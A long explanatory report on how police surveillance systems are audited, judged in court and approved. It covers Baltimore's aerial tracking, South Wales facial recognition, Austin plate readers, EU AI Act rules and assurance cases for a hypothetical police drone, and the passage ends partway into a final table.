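The 45-day retention limit failed because the company kept a whole day's imagery of the whole area whenever the police asked about a crime and the planes had captured anything relevant that day. Its software couldn't reliably save part of an image, and the company also thought that prosecutors or defendants might want the rest. The company deleted nothing for the first three months. The auditors concluded that a substantial majority of the imagery would stay on file indefinitely, and that nothing stopped the police from using it in other cases.

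The programme aided about 200 cases. If these fell at random across the 184 days of the trial, about two-thirds of those days would have at least one. An exception for ongoing investigations could therefore cover most of the archive, even though the contract still required deletion after 45 days.

The company's compliance officer had been auditing data access and reporting to the police every week, but did not check some of the issues that concerned the Policing Project. The contract also required an independent auditor of the company's internal operations, but the auditor did not start until July because nobody had secured the funding before the first flights in May.

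The Policing Project's audit had weaknesses. Pandemic travel rules kept its staff out of Baltimore, so they relied on documents, interviews and video calls. 1619 Education reports that the foundation that funded the flights also paid for the $80,000 audit. This is less worrying because the auditors did not approve of everything.

The Policing Project had told the city's lawyers about the errors before the hearing and expected them to correct the record. The lawyers filed a correction, but it still suggested that all tracking began at crime scenes. The Policing Project did not accuse the lawyers of bad faith. Even so, the panel upheld a more limited programme than the one the police were running.

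### How a dot gets a name

The full Fourth Circuit reheard *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* and reversed the panel in June 2021, by a vote of 8–7 according to ABA Journal's *Spy plane surveillance violates Fourth Amendment, en banc appeals court rules*. Chief Judge Roger Gregory wrote that accessing the surveillance data was a search because it let police draw conclusions from the whole of a person's movements, and that doing so without a warrant violated the Fourth Amendment.

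The majority was concerned with thousands of images in sequence, although a single image with one dot in it identifies nobody. Stevenson (2022), in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Dep't*, summarises the ruling as saying that police could identify people by analysing points in their location history. Most people sleep at home and return to the same few places, so the start and end of a track can reveal a lot.

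Suppose a person who appears only as a dot leaves a house on Alder Street at 7:40 a.m. and walks to a hospital, and property and licensing records list three adults at the house, one of them a nurse. The police would then have a likely name for that person without seeing their face.

In one investigation, Baltimore's analysts tracked a suspect past a shop's camera and worked out exactly when he had passed it. Detectives found his face in the shop's video, identified him with facial recognition software and arrested him. Another tracked subject passed more than 70 city cameras. None of this required breaching the resolution limit, and the contract listed street cameras and plate readers as systems to connect. The phrase "one pixel per person" was therefore misleading about the programme, although it fairly described the photographs. Similarly, a person whose face is perfectly blurred may still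 be recognisable by their walk and outline.

The two rulings differ mainly on whether to judge the planes alone or together with the cameras on the ground. The 2020 majority noted that the plaintiffs had challenged only the planes, and that the Supreme Court had allowed far more detailed aerial photography. It also gave weight to Baltimore's murder rate, with more than 300 killings in each of the previous five years. These are serious arguments, and seven of the fifteen judges still dissented in 2021. But a city that buys a camera to connect it to other cameras should expect a court to consider them together.

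By then the city had ended the programme and deleted most of the imagery. It kept 953,337 cropped images of the original 6.7 million, or 14.2%, and argued that the deletion left the court little to decide. The majority disagreed, because the police had kept the part they wanted. Gregory called the retained data the needle that the programme had been designed to find in the haystack. Vendors that advertise how much data they delete should also explain how they choose what to keep.

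### Facial recognition in Cardiff

In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal of England and Wales considered a system with better safeguards than Baltimore's. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, objected to the force's use of live facial recognition at two places in Cardiff, in December 2017 and March 2018. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of several hundred people.

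The court acknowledged that the system almost immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone who didn't match, and that an officer reviewed each possible match before anybody acted on it. It also rejected Bridges's argument that the two deployments were disproportionate.

Bridges still won on three other grounds. European human rights law requires any interference with private life to be "in accordance with the law", so clear rules must limit officials' discretion. The force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. One watchlist category covered people about whom the police wanted intelligence, which could include almost anyone. Deleting non-matches did not solve this problem, because the software would have deleted them just as quickly if the watchlist had been full of peaceful protesters. The force's data protection impact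 assessment was also deficient because it wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to private life.

The third ground concerned bias. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider how their decisions affect equality. South Wales Police had never checked, directly or through an independent tester, whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer would not release details of its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The judges found this understandable but said the force could not delegate its duty. Having an officer review the matches was not enough either, since people also make mistakes. The force lost on this ground because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased, though the court did not find that it was.

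According to the force's figures, roughly four in five alerts for women were false, compared with two in three for men. The system had deleted the data on everyone who walked past without triggering an alert, so nobody could calculate the error rates for women and men or confirm the apparent bias.

If the software wrongly flags 80 women and 120 men in a crowd of 20,000 women and 30,000 men, the error rate is 0.4% for both. With the same errors in a crowd of 10,000 women and 40,000 men, the rates are 0.8% for women and 0.3% for men. Deleting the passers-by's data protected them, but it also removed the numbers needed to check for bias. A police force could avoid this problem by testing the software on volunteers before using it on a crowd.

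### France's eight permitted events

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of algorithmic video surveillance at large events, including the Paris Olympics, until 31 March 2025. The software was allowed to detect eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, people or vehicles going the wrong way, entry into a closed area, a person on the ground after a fall, crowd surges, overcrowding and fire. The law banned facial recognition and any other biometric identification. An alert only drew an operator's attention to a screen, and a person decided what to do.

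An evaluation committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in January 2025 that the software's performance varied widely by event type, operator, camera position and setting. The software did best at spotting people in closed areas and movement in the wrong direction. Results for overcrowding were mixed, partly because the software struggled to count people in dense crowds. Crowd surges were hard to define and detect, and results for falls, fires and weapons gave little reason for confidence.

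Detection of abandoned objects performed poorly. Of 270 alerts on the national railway's cameras, 62% were false and only 21, or about one in 13, were useful to staff. An operator who has dismissed a dozen alerts in a row might well dismiss the next one, even if it is useful.

As with the rules for drones, software was better at detecting boundary crossings than at judging intentions. For example, whether a suitcase has been abandoned depends partly on whether its owner means to come back for it. The ban on facial recognition addressed a real objection to the trial, but it did not affect whether the permitted functions worked.

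Parliament tried to extend the trial to March 2027. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 on procedural grounds, because it had too little connection with the transport security bill that contained it. The Council did not rule on the technology. The original authorisation had already lapsed. The government then added a new authorisation, running to the end of 2027, to its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, so the legality of later use depends on the final text of that law.

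### Austin's 286 stop forms

Austin, Texas, had some of the strictest rules in the United States for licence-plate cameras. Police had to delete plate data after seven days unless an investigation needed it, and could not use the cameras to investigate people's immigration status, protests or reproductive care. The city council also required an audit before deciding whether to continue the camera trial. The Austin Office of the City Auditor's *APD License Plate Reader* (2025) covers the first nine months of the trial, from March to December 2024, and concludes that the police generally complied.

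| What the city wanted to know | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Were stops after a plate match justified? | All 286 stop forms | No unjustified stops |
| How many plates did the cameras scan? | Police estimate of 75 million | Auditors could not verify Flock's scans in any quarter |
| Did police follow the sharing rules? | Three requests, all granted | All for permitted types of crime |
| Did officers document their searches? | Search records | Some lacked a case number or reason; no rate given |

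The auditors read every form, so the result for stops has no sampling error. As evidence about future stops, zero failures in 286 is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 1%, at 95% confidence. Officers also wrote the forms themselves, and the audit would have missed any stop that nobody recorded.

The audit reports 13,122 matches and no "non-correlating alerts", a phrase the auditors took to mean unjustified stops. If a camera misread a plate and the officer noticed before pulling anyone over, the error would not count. The 286 forms can cover only about 2% of the matches, and the audit gives no error rate for the rest.

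The missing search rate emerged two weeks after the auditors presented their report. Austin Chronicle's *Emails reveal improper use by APD of license plate reader program* quotes an email in which an assistant police chief gave council aides the share of searches with neither a case number nor a clear permitted reason. That share was more than 20% in the second quarter of 2024, 11% in the third, 16% in the fourth and more than 20% again in early 2025. The department had described a "high degree of compliance" in its reply to the auditors.

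The assistant chief wrote that neither the council nor department policy required a case number, but the auditors say the department's own order did. An undocumented search may be proper, but it is hard to check afterwards. The EFF says the audit revealed "systematic compliance failures". That overstates what the auditors wrote, though the email supports the claim more than the audit does.

The deletion rule also caused problems with the anonymised scan counts. Police staff had to copy the counts before Flock's system deleted them, and they repeatedly missed the deadline, leaving gaps of between half a day and several weeks. The department said Flock had told it the counts would last 30 days. The department has received them automatically since November 2024.

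The auditors also found that the contract gave Flock a perpetual right to use "aggregated" data after removing personal information, but did not define personal information. They warned that Flock could therefore keep some data past the seven-day limit and that outside agencies might obtain it, but did not report that this had happened. According to the Chronicle, the police had known about the wording when the city signed and thought it acceptable. The Daily Texan's *Austin to end license plate data collection program following audit, community pushback* (2025) reports that the city announced on 3 June that the programme would end that month.

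### A legal standard that changed after deployment

Even an accurate audit can go out of date when a court changes the law. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court considered a "geofence warrant". Here, a geofence is an area on a map that police want to search for phones, not a boundary that keeps a drone in.

After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police obtained a warrant for Google's records of phones within 150 metres of the building, from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. Google first supplied data without names. The police narrowed the list in two more steps and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

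The court held that the police carried out a Fourth Amendment search when they acquired this data, because people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons, and three justices dissented. The ruling does not ban geofence warrants. The court left the appeals court to decide whether this one was specific enough and supported by enough evidence. A legal check limited to whether the police had a warrant would have passed this search in 2019, but the search's lawfulness was still undecided seven years later.

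Duration was a central issue. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected longer records of phone locations. A panel of the Fourth Circuit later held that two hours of Chatrie's data was too little to count as a search. A programmer could then have cited that ruling to support writing "under two hours, no search" into a legal layer. The Supreme Court has now rejected the argument that a short period takes phone data outside the Fourth Amendment, so the same code, unchanged, would give the wrong answer.

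Baltimore's contractor had relied on a similar threshold, telling analysts to limit multi-day tracking to four days per request so that they stayed under a seven-day limit it drew from *Carpenter*. Such a limit is now a poor way to avoid needing a warrant for phone records. *Chatrie* doesn't decide whether this also applies to plate cameras or planes, which record what anyone on the street could see. However, Trau (2026) reports in *Are Flock cameras next* that the ruling has already raised questions about Flock's network.

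Google had made a more durable change in July 2025, when it moved this location history from its own servers to users' devices. It told the court that it can no longer answer geofence warrants for the data. If that is right, the design protects users against this kind of request however a court rules.

### What the designers' documents left out

| System | What the documents described | What reviewers learned | Where they learned it |
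|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore's planes | One pixel per person, 45-day deletion, tracking from crime scenes | Tracking over several days, most imagery kept | Analysts' reports and staff interviews |
| South Wales facial recognition | Fast deletion, human review | No clear limits on who or where, no bias check | The force's policies and its evidence in court |
| French video trial | Eight event types, no facial recognition | Large differences in usefulness between events | Operators' results |
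| Austin's plate readers | Seven-day deletion, documented searches | Missing reasons, unverifiable counts, a loose contract | Search records, the contract and a later email |

A laboratory given only the software could have found some of the French problems, but hardly any of the others. The resolution limit in Baltimore and the deletion feature in Wales both appear to have worked as designed. The problems there were in policies, contracts and police requests, and reviewers found them by reading those documents. This also explains how a court could describe Baltimore's programme as carefully limited in November 2020 and hold it unconstitutional the following June, when the cameras were the same but a second set of judges had the audit.

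Courts usually examine the facts about a surveillance system late. The Baltimore ruling came almost eight months after the last flight, and Bridges waited for a ruling until more than two and a half years after the first deployment he had challenged. An auditor can report while a system is still running, but only with access from the start. In Baltimore, the contract secured that access before the first flight. Without that access, the full court might have had to rely on the city's description alone.

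## Certification and regulatory approval

Audits and court rulings usually come after police have started using a system, so a cautious buyer looks for official approval beforehand. An approval means that a particular body was satisfied on a particular question by the evidence it saw. For example, an aviation authority considers whether a drone might fall on someone, while a city council considers whether the police should own it at all. A vendor can truthfully advertise a drone as approved after satisfying either body, and few residents will know which one approved it.

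### Live face recognition under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets duties for others it classes as high-risk. One ban covers police use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible places, which means identifying people from a distance, usually by their faces, while they are still there. Adding a short delay, such as a few seconds, does not avoid the ban. The Act's prohibitions became enforceable on 2 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS.

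Article 5 allows exceptions where the use is strictly necessary. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or try to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life. They may also look for a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. The list includes murder and armed robbery but not ordinary burglary, so a European force couldn't scan the streets around Alder Street for the burglar's face based on the call alone.

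Even when an exception applies, national law must permit the use, and the police force must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or an independent authority must then authorise each use in advance, after finding it necessary, proportionate, and limited in time, place and targets. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation but must apply for it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results.

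The Act therefore leaves questions of judgement to a person who examines the individual case. Software could usefully refuse to start without an authorisation number, but a maker can't obtain the authorisation for its customers, so it can't sell a system that satisfies Article 5 by itself. The ban covers only live identification. If police film a crowd and run facial recognition on the recording the next day, the Act treats the software as high-risk and applies a looser authorisation rule.

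### Who checks a high-risk system

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine the training and test data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in logging and human oversight. For remote biometric identification, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though a country can drop this rule for police if it considers the rule disproportionate.

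The minimum log for these systems records when someone used the system, which database it searched, the images that produced a match, and who checked the match. It need not include the faces that didn't match. A police force that kept only this log would struggle, as South Wales Police did, to calculate error rates for women and men.

Before selling a system, its maker must show that the system meets these duties, a process called conformity assessment. For most systems on the Act's stand-alone high-risk list, including those in its law enforcement category, the maker does the assessment itself. A maker of biometric systems may do so only if it has fully applied either harmonised standards (technical standards that the EU has recognised for this purpose) or an official substitute. Otherwise, an outside body must do the assessment. For police systems, that body is a public regulator, normally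 the data protection authority.

The standards are late, and CMS names delayed standards and guidance among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. A July timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, lists guidelines on risk and quality management that the European Commission has yet to issue (FPF, 2026). The delay could mean more outside scrutiny of biometric systems for now, because makers can't apply standards that aren't ready. Once the standards are ready, more makers will be able to assess their own systems.

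Regulation 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties for stand-alone systems, including those for law enforcement, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. Systems sold before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although the Act as adopted gave older systems for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply. A vendor that advertises compliance with the high-risk rules in October 2026 is therefore claiming to meet duties that don't yet apply.

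Much ordinary police surveillance may not fall under the rules for high-risk systems. A number plate isn't biometric data, and the law enforcement category covers only specific uses, such as assessing the reliability of evidence or the risk that someone will reoffend. A drone that detects a person without identifying or profiling them probably isn't high-risk just because the police own it.

### Why an aviation approval ignores the camera

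In the EU, drone flights too risky for the lightest rules usually need an authorisation. The operator can apply with a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) or, for some common types of flight, a ready-made assessment. *A Retrieval-Augmented Language Assistant for Unmanned Aircraft Safety Assessment and Regulatory Compliance* describes how assessors spend much of their effort finding the relevant passages in rules, guidance and national interpretations. EU aviation rules cover police drones only where a country opts in, but a national authority can ask its police for the same kind of assessment.

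SORA's target is at most one death on the ground per million flight hours. Suppose a falling drone would kill anyone within an area of 8 square metres. Over a neighbourhood with 5,000 people per square kilometre, all outdoors, it would kill 0.04 people on average. To meet the target, the drone must go out of control no more than once in 40,000 hours. Over a vigil with one person for every 2 square metres, the limit would be once in 4 million hours. In practice, SORA uses tables that combine the drone's size and speed, the population below and the air traffic nearby to sort flights into six levels. Higher levels require more safety measures and stronger evidence for them.

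SORA also has a containment requirement, because a drone that leaves its planned volume may reach people whom the calculation left out. Under version 2.0, a drone flying next to a large gathering must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per flight hour of leaving the planned volume, and no single failure may carry it past the surrounding safety buffer. Version 2.5 grades containment as low, medium or high. A force that flew 600 missions a month at 14 minutes each, roughly San Francisco's rate, would fly 1,680 hours a year. At the 1 in 10,000 limit, it could expect a drone to leave its planned volume about once every six years.

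These numbers are demanding, and a verified geofence like NASA's is good evidence for meeting them. But the calculation includes people only as population density. Replacing an ordinary camera with a face-recognising one of the same weight wouldn't change any of the numbers. SORA expressly excludes privacy. EU drone rules require the applicant to sign a statement that the flight will comply with privacy and data protection law, but the aviation authority doesn't test whether the filming is lawful.

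### Data protection certificates and impact assessments

Under Article 42 of the GDPR, an accredited body or a regulator can certify for up to three years that an organisation's data processing meets approved criteria. Certification is voluntary and doesn't reduce the organisation's legal responsibility. Because it applies to an organisation's processing, a drone can't be sold with a certificate that covers what its buyer later films.

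The Law Enforcement Directive, which governs most police surveillance in the EU, has no certification scheme. A vendor's certificate for its cloud storage may be good evidence about the storage, but it doesn't help establish that the police had a lawful reason to fly a drone.

A police force must carry out a data protection impact assessment when planned processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The force describes the processing, the risks and the safeguards. If the risk would remain high despite the safeguards, it must consult the regulator before processing starts. Because the force itself judges the remaining risk, it largely decides whether an outsider reads the assessment, which it has no general duty to publish. The flaws in South Wales Police's assessment had legal consequences only because Ed Bridges sued.

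### Conditions that a city can attach

American cities have little say over where drones fly. WVTF's *Norfolk shelves drone ordinance ahead of scheduled council vote* (2026) explains that the FAA controls the airspace, so Norfolk, Virginia, proposed to regulate only take-offs and landings on city property. But a city can decide what its own police buy and how they use it. In the United States, the city's approval is often the only one that considers whom the camera will watch.

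Some cities require police to report on a surveillance technology before the city decides whether to approve it. In Alexandria, Virginia, police must explain a technology's purpose, safeguards and cost, and whether it uses AI, at least 45 days before a public hearing. Approval can last up to five years, with annual reports, according to FOX 5 DC's *Alexandria leaders moves forward with new rules for oversight of police surveillance*. Police in Berkeley, California, sought approval for a drone use policy in March 2026. In *Revised Agenda Material for Supplemental #2*, Ishii and Lunaparra (2026) proposed revisions meant to balance the technology's value with privacy and civil liberties, partly in response to reported security failures in neighbouring jurisdictions.

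A council can only assess what it knows about. Denver replaced its Flock cameras with Axon's after learning that its data was going to 81 agencies in Colorado and more than 6,000 nationally. A councilwoman said the city hadn't known it had agreed to this, according to Denver7's *Denver weighs stricter rules on surveillance technology*. Police can also skip required steps. Some Nashville council members say their police started a drone-as-first-responder trial without the public steps that city law already required, according to NewsChannel 5's *Police drone bill advances in Nashville amid debate over surveillance*.

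Durham, North Carolina, added conditions after approving a purchase. In June 2026, its council approved a $16 million contract with Axon for police technology, by a vote of 6–1 over eight years according to Government Technology's *New Police Tech Contract Ignites Privacy Debate in Durham, N.C*. Two weeks later, before the city formally executed the contract, the council passed a resolution limiting how police may use such technology. The Herald-Sun's *N.C. City Sets Strict Limits on Police Drones, Cameras and Surveillance Data* (2026) lists its conditions, some of which are much easier to verify than others:

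| Durham's condition | How the city could check it |
|---|---|
| The council reviews every future surveillance contract | Compare purchases with council records |
| The city holds the encryption keys "to the maximum extent" | Inspect the system's set-up |
| Vendors may not train AI on city data | Mostly by trusting the vendor, unless the contract allows an inspection |
| No help with federal immigration enforcement, except in an active criminal or national security investigation | Compare stated reasons with case files |
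| No sharing with other governments unless the law requires it | Check access settings and export logs |

If the city alone held the keys, the vendor couldn't read the stored video or train on it. But a vendor generally needs to decrypt video to analyse it, and the words "to the maximum extent" allow that. The rules apply to the city's own contracts and conduct. Staff who break them face discipline, but the resolution created no new criminal offence.

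New Orleans relies more on reporting. An ordinance its council approved on 6 August 2026 requires monthly flight logs, public data on deployments and quarterly updates that cover policy compliance. The public data include each flight's location, purpose, duration and outcome, according to New Orleans City Council's *Joint Budget/Audit/Board of Review and Governmental Affairs Committee Meeting Summary* (2026). The police must also name the supervising officer and the agency that asked for the drone. This would show, for example, how often federal agencies ask, which San Francisco's public log doesn't show.

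According to Axios' *NOPD releases drone use map amid calls for program suspension* (2026), opponents of the programme told a council committee that 93.1% of more than 1,000 flight records from January 2025 to January 2026 lacked incident details, as did all 187 from the next two months. The police superintendent replied that a survey showed majority support for the department's technology, which does not address the missing details. The department released a map of its flights the same day, and its first report under the ordinance was still due in early September.

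The new rules don't provide for anyone outside the police to check the entries. On 1 July, a month before the vote, the department had dropped a required quarterly review by its own professional standards bureau, according to a news report on the Metropolitan Crime Commission's website. Those reviewers could presumably have compared flights with case files, which council members can't easily do with a published log. Civil liberties groups also wanted flight paths, a way for the public to complain and penalties for noncompliance, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*. An earlier model ordinance by the ACLU of Northern California (2014) would have required police to report complaints, audit results and policy violations every year.

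### New proposals for outside checking

The preprint *ARC*, which criticises people for mistaking capability for permission, proposes three layers of approval. A laboratory would test the AI model, an independent body would certify the whole robot, and the operator of a site would authorise its use there. Each authorisation would cover one robot, one type of task and one site, so a hospital robot authorised to deliver meals would need another authorisation to help lift patients.

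In *ARC*, a robot starts with provisional status. In the paper's example, it earns full status after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. Even 400 hours without an intervention would be weak evidence of such a low rate, because showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25 per 100 hours would take about 1,200 hours without one. *ARC* describes its thresholds as proposals that still need testing. Its best idea is that an authorisation lapses automatically when the robot's record falls below the standard, without waiting for a renewal date.

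*ARC* doesn't cover surveillance in any useful way. Its test suites are for healthcare, administration and industry, and the incidents it rates most serious involve injury or harm to vulnerable people. If a drone filmed the wrong family, the operator would probably log a "procedural deviation" and keep flying. A drone overhead would get the lowest rating for human contact, even if it were filming inside a bedroom. The site operator grants the final authorisation, so without outside oversight a police department would be authorising itself. Wybe Labs, the company behind *ARC*, designed two of its three layers, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

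California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, creates a state registry of AI auditors. A city could hire a registered auditor to examine its police drone programme, so the law may help cities find somebody accountable. But registering an auditor doesn't approve any surveillance system. It also doesn't guarantee that the auditor will see the search logs and contracts that mattered in Baltimore and Austin, because access depends on the terms of each audit.

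### What reopens an approval

| Route | Evidence submitted | Who sees it | What triggers a new assessment | What remains unexamined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live biometric identification, EU | Rights assessment and reasons for this use | Court or independent authority | Each new use | Filming that identifies nobody at the time |
| High-risk AI, EU | Technical documentation, test results | The maker, or a regulator for some police biometrics | A substantial modification; outside certificates also expire within four years | Whether a particular use is lawful |
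| Drone flight, EU | Risk assessment, containment evidence | Aviation authority | A significant change to the operation, or expiry | What the camera films and who gets the video |
| GDPR certificate | Description of processing and controls | Accredited body or regulator | Expiry within three years, or failure to meet the criteria | Processing outside the certificate |
| Impact assessment, EU | The force's account of risks and safeguards | The force, sometimes the regulator | A change in the risk | Whether staff follow the safeguards |
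| City approval, US | Impact report, use policy, later logs | Council, usually the public | A new purchase or expiry, depending on the city | Whether the stated reasons are true |
| *ARC* (proposal) | Model tests, certification, supervised hours | Reviewers and the site operator | A serious incident or a failed threshold | The purpose of the surveillance |

A system can become much more intrusive without triggering most of these reassessments. Suppose a European force connects its drone video to its number-plate cameras, which makes people blurred in the video easier to identify. The drone's flight authorisation remains valid because its weight and route haven't changed. If neither system was high-risk before, the connection may not make either one high-risk. The force should revise its impact assessment, but the people responsible for noticing this are the same people who wanted the connection.

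## How to build an assurance case, and how much evidence it needs

Each official approval covers one question, so a city that wants to know whether its whole drone programme stays within its limits has to combine approvals with proofs, tests and audits. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and railways combine such evidence in an assurance case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the drone stays out of the closed zone around the hospital helipad". Each step of the argument links a claim to smaller ones that support it. The smallest claims rest on evidence, such as test results or a formal proof. An assumption is something taken as given, such as wind speeds below 8 metres per second.

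Bloomfield and Rushby (*Assurance 2.0*, 2020) want each step from smaller claims to a larger one to be deductive wherever possible, meaning that the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are. Suppose the Alder Street department claims that every launch passed the legal check because the dispatch software runs the check before it starts the motors. This step isn't deductive, since an officer might launch the drone by hand. The department also needs to claim that nobody can bypass the dispatch software, and to support that claim with separate evidence.

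Evidence must also be much more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a measure of this, in which *e* is the evidence and *c* the claim:

(P(*e* if *c* is true) − P(*e* if *c* is false)) / (P(*e* if *c* is true) + P(*e* if *c* is false))

A result near 1 means the evidence is strong, zero means it is worthless, and a negative result means it counts against the claim. Suppose officers review their own flight log and find nothing unlawful. This might be 98% likely if every flight was lawful and 95% likely if some weren't, because the officers had entered plausible reasons for those flights, so the measure is about 0.02. Suppose instead that an outsider submits 60 forbidden requests and the system refuses them all. The chance of this is 94% if the system misses one forbidden request in 1,000, but only 4.6% if it misses one in 20. The test scores about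 0.91 as evidence for the lower miss rate over the higher one. Bloomfield and Rushby generally prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to exact figures, which seems wise when the probabilities are guesses.

They distinguish two kinds of defeater. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, for example, that the log leaves out launches by hand. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a video of the drone over the helipad.

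### Arguing that a system is ethical

Most assurance cases concern physical safety. In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) extend the method to ethics with a reusable template called PRAISE. Its top claim is that using the system for a stated purpose, in a stated context, will be ethically acceptable. They define this to mean that the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it.

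To support the claim, the maker draws up three tables listing who benefits, who bears the remaining risks, and whose control over their own lives the system limits. The maker must then argue that these benefits, risks and limits are distributed fairly. This argument about justice takes priority and sits directly beneath the top claim. Openness about the system and the decisions behind it supports every other part of the case.

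For Alder Street, the department might record that the caller gets a faster response and that the neighbours gain some safety but lose some privacy. The mourners at the vigil would put up with a police drone and gain almost nothing. Under PRAISE, no group may bear only risk, so the department would have to change the plan or give up the flight. It would also need people's informed consent, or consent from a trustworthy regulator where asking everyone is impractical, as it usually is with drone surveillance.

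In the last step, a mixed team and the affected people, or their representatives, work back and forth between intuitions, principles and practical facts until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. The dead man's sister and the father who wants police protection at the vigil may never reach that point. Porter and colleagues say the test is whether an objection would be reasonable, which stops one person from vetoing everything but gives considerable power to whoever decides what is reasonable. Porter and colleagues therefore recommend including an independent participant and adequately representing the most vulnerable groups.

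Porter and colleagues illustrate PRAISE only with a hypothetical robot taxi service. They acknowledge that its main practical limitation is that it lacks defined methods for measuring things such as invasions of privacy. They insist that PRAISE is a framework for human deliberation and that nobody should automate it or use it as a checklist, so a vendor couldn't build it into a drone's ethical layer.

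*Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) focuses on how to build the case. A project team reflects on its ethical goals, acts on them during development, and justifies its claims with evidence of those actions. Each goal should name the system, the context and the value at stake. For example, "police can use this drone on burglary calls without recording uninvolved neighbours" is specific enough to argue about, unlike "the drone is ethical".

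Burr and Leslie also ask the team to write down its warrants, the assumptions that connect evidence to claims. In their example, a knocking sound is good evidence that a friend is at the door only if the friend is due then. Likewise, a log with no violations is good evidence of lawful flying only if someone would have noticed and recorded a violation.

Burr and Leslie anticipate the objection that a company could use an assurance case to make an unethical project look respectable, and reply that a fully written argument is easier to attack than a slogan. This is true if outsiders can read it and have the time and skill to find its weak points. They also quote the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who said that active checking is "pretty hard for many of us".

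### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. It exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, an assurance case for the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. *Normalisation of Deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes his finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers".

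*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) explains how this happened. The Ministry of Defence had outsourced the safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base had no part in it, and few knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although nobody had properly dealt with 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The review, quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

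Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to be self-fulfilling prophecies, and that auditors checked the process behind them more than whether they were right. A surveillance vendor writing a case for its own drone could easily repeat these mistakes, especially if its police customers already believe their flights are lawful. A city council could then receive hundreds of pages of evidence without learning that officers can launch the drone manually.

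Even so, Haddon-Cave calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He shares the view of two safety engineers, Tim Kelly and John McDermid (who also worked on PRAISE), that a case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and not that "the system is safe", so he wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority (MAA).

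### Looking for reasons the case is wrong

To counter self-confirming cases, Bloomfield and Rushby propose searching for defeaters as systematically as engineers search for hazards. One way is to write a countercase, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For Alder Street, somebody would argue as strongly as possible that the programme films people unlawfully.

The department must then deal with each defeater. It can show that the objection is mistaken, change the system or the case, or openly accept a small remaining doubt. But according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if nobody can remove or reduce a significant doubt, the case has failed to establish its top claim. The department would then have to narrow its claim or stop flying.

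A defeater search can also become a paperwork exercise, because a vendor could list 40 easy objections and answer them all. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poor documentation lets people game audits and project false confidence. They propose a standard card that records who raised a defeater, which component it affects, the reason for dismissing it, what risk remains and what should prompt a new review. They based the card on 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but they have not yet run user studies, so there is no good evidence yet that it helps people find better defeaters.

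Language models can easily produce objections to an assurance case, known as defeaters. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites an earlier comparison that found model-written assurance material "relatively good" but insufficient for certifying critical systems without human help. The best defeaters for a police drone will probably come from people who want the claim to fail, such as a defence lawyer or an unhappy neighbour. A city could give one of them access to the system and pay them to write the countercase.

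### A case for the Alder Street drone

No evidence can establish that the department's drone "is lawful" in general, partly because courts can change the law after the tests. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, ties every claim to a particular system configuration, set of tasks, environment, authority structure and body of evidence. The department can likewise replace its general claim with several narrower ones. In this constructed case, they all apply to version 4.2 of the software.

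| Bounded claim | Evidence required | Strongest defeater | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
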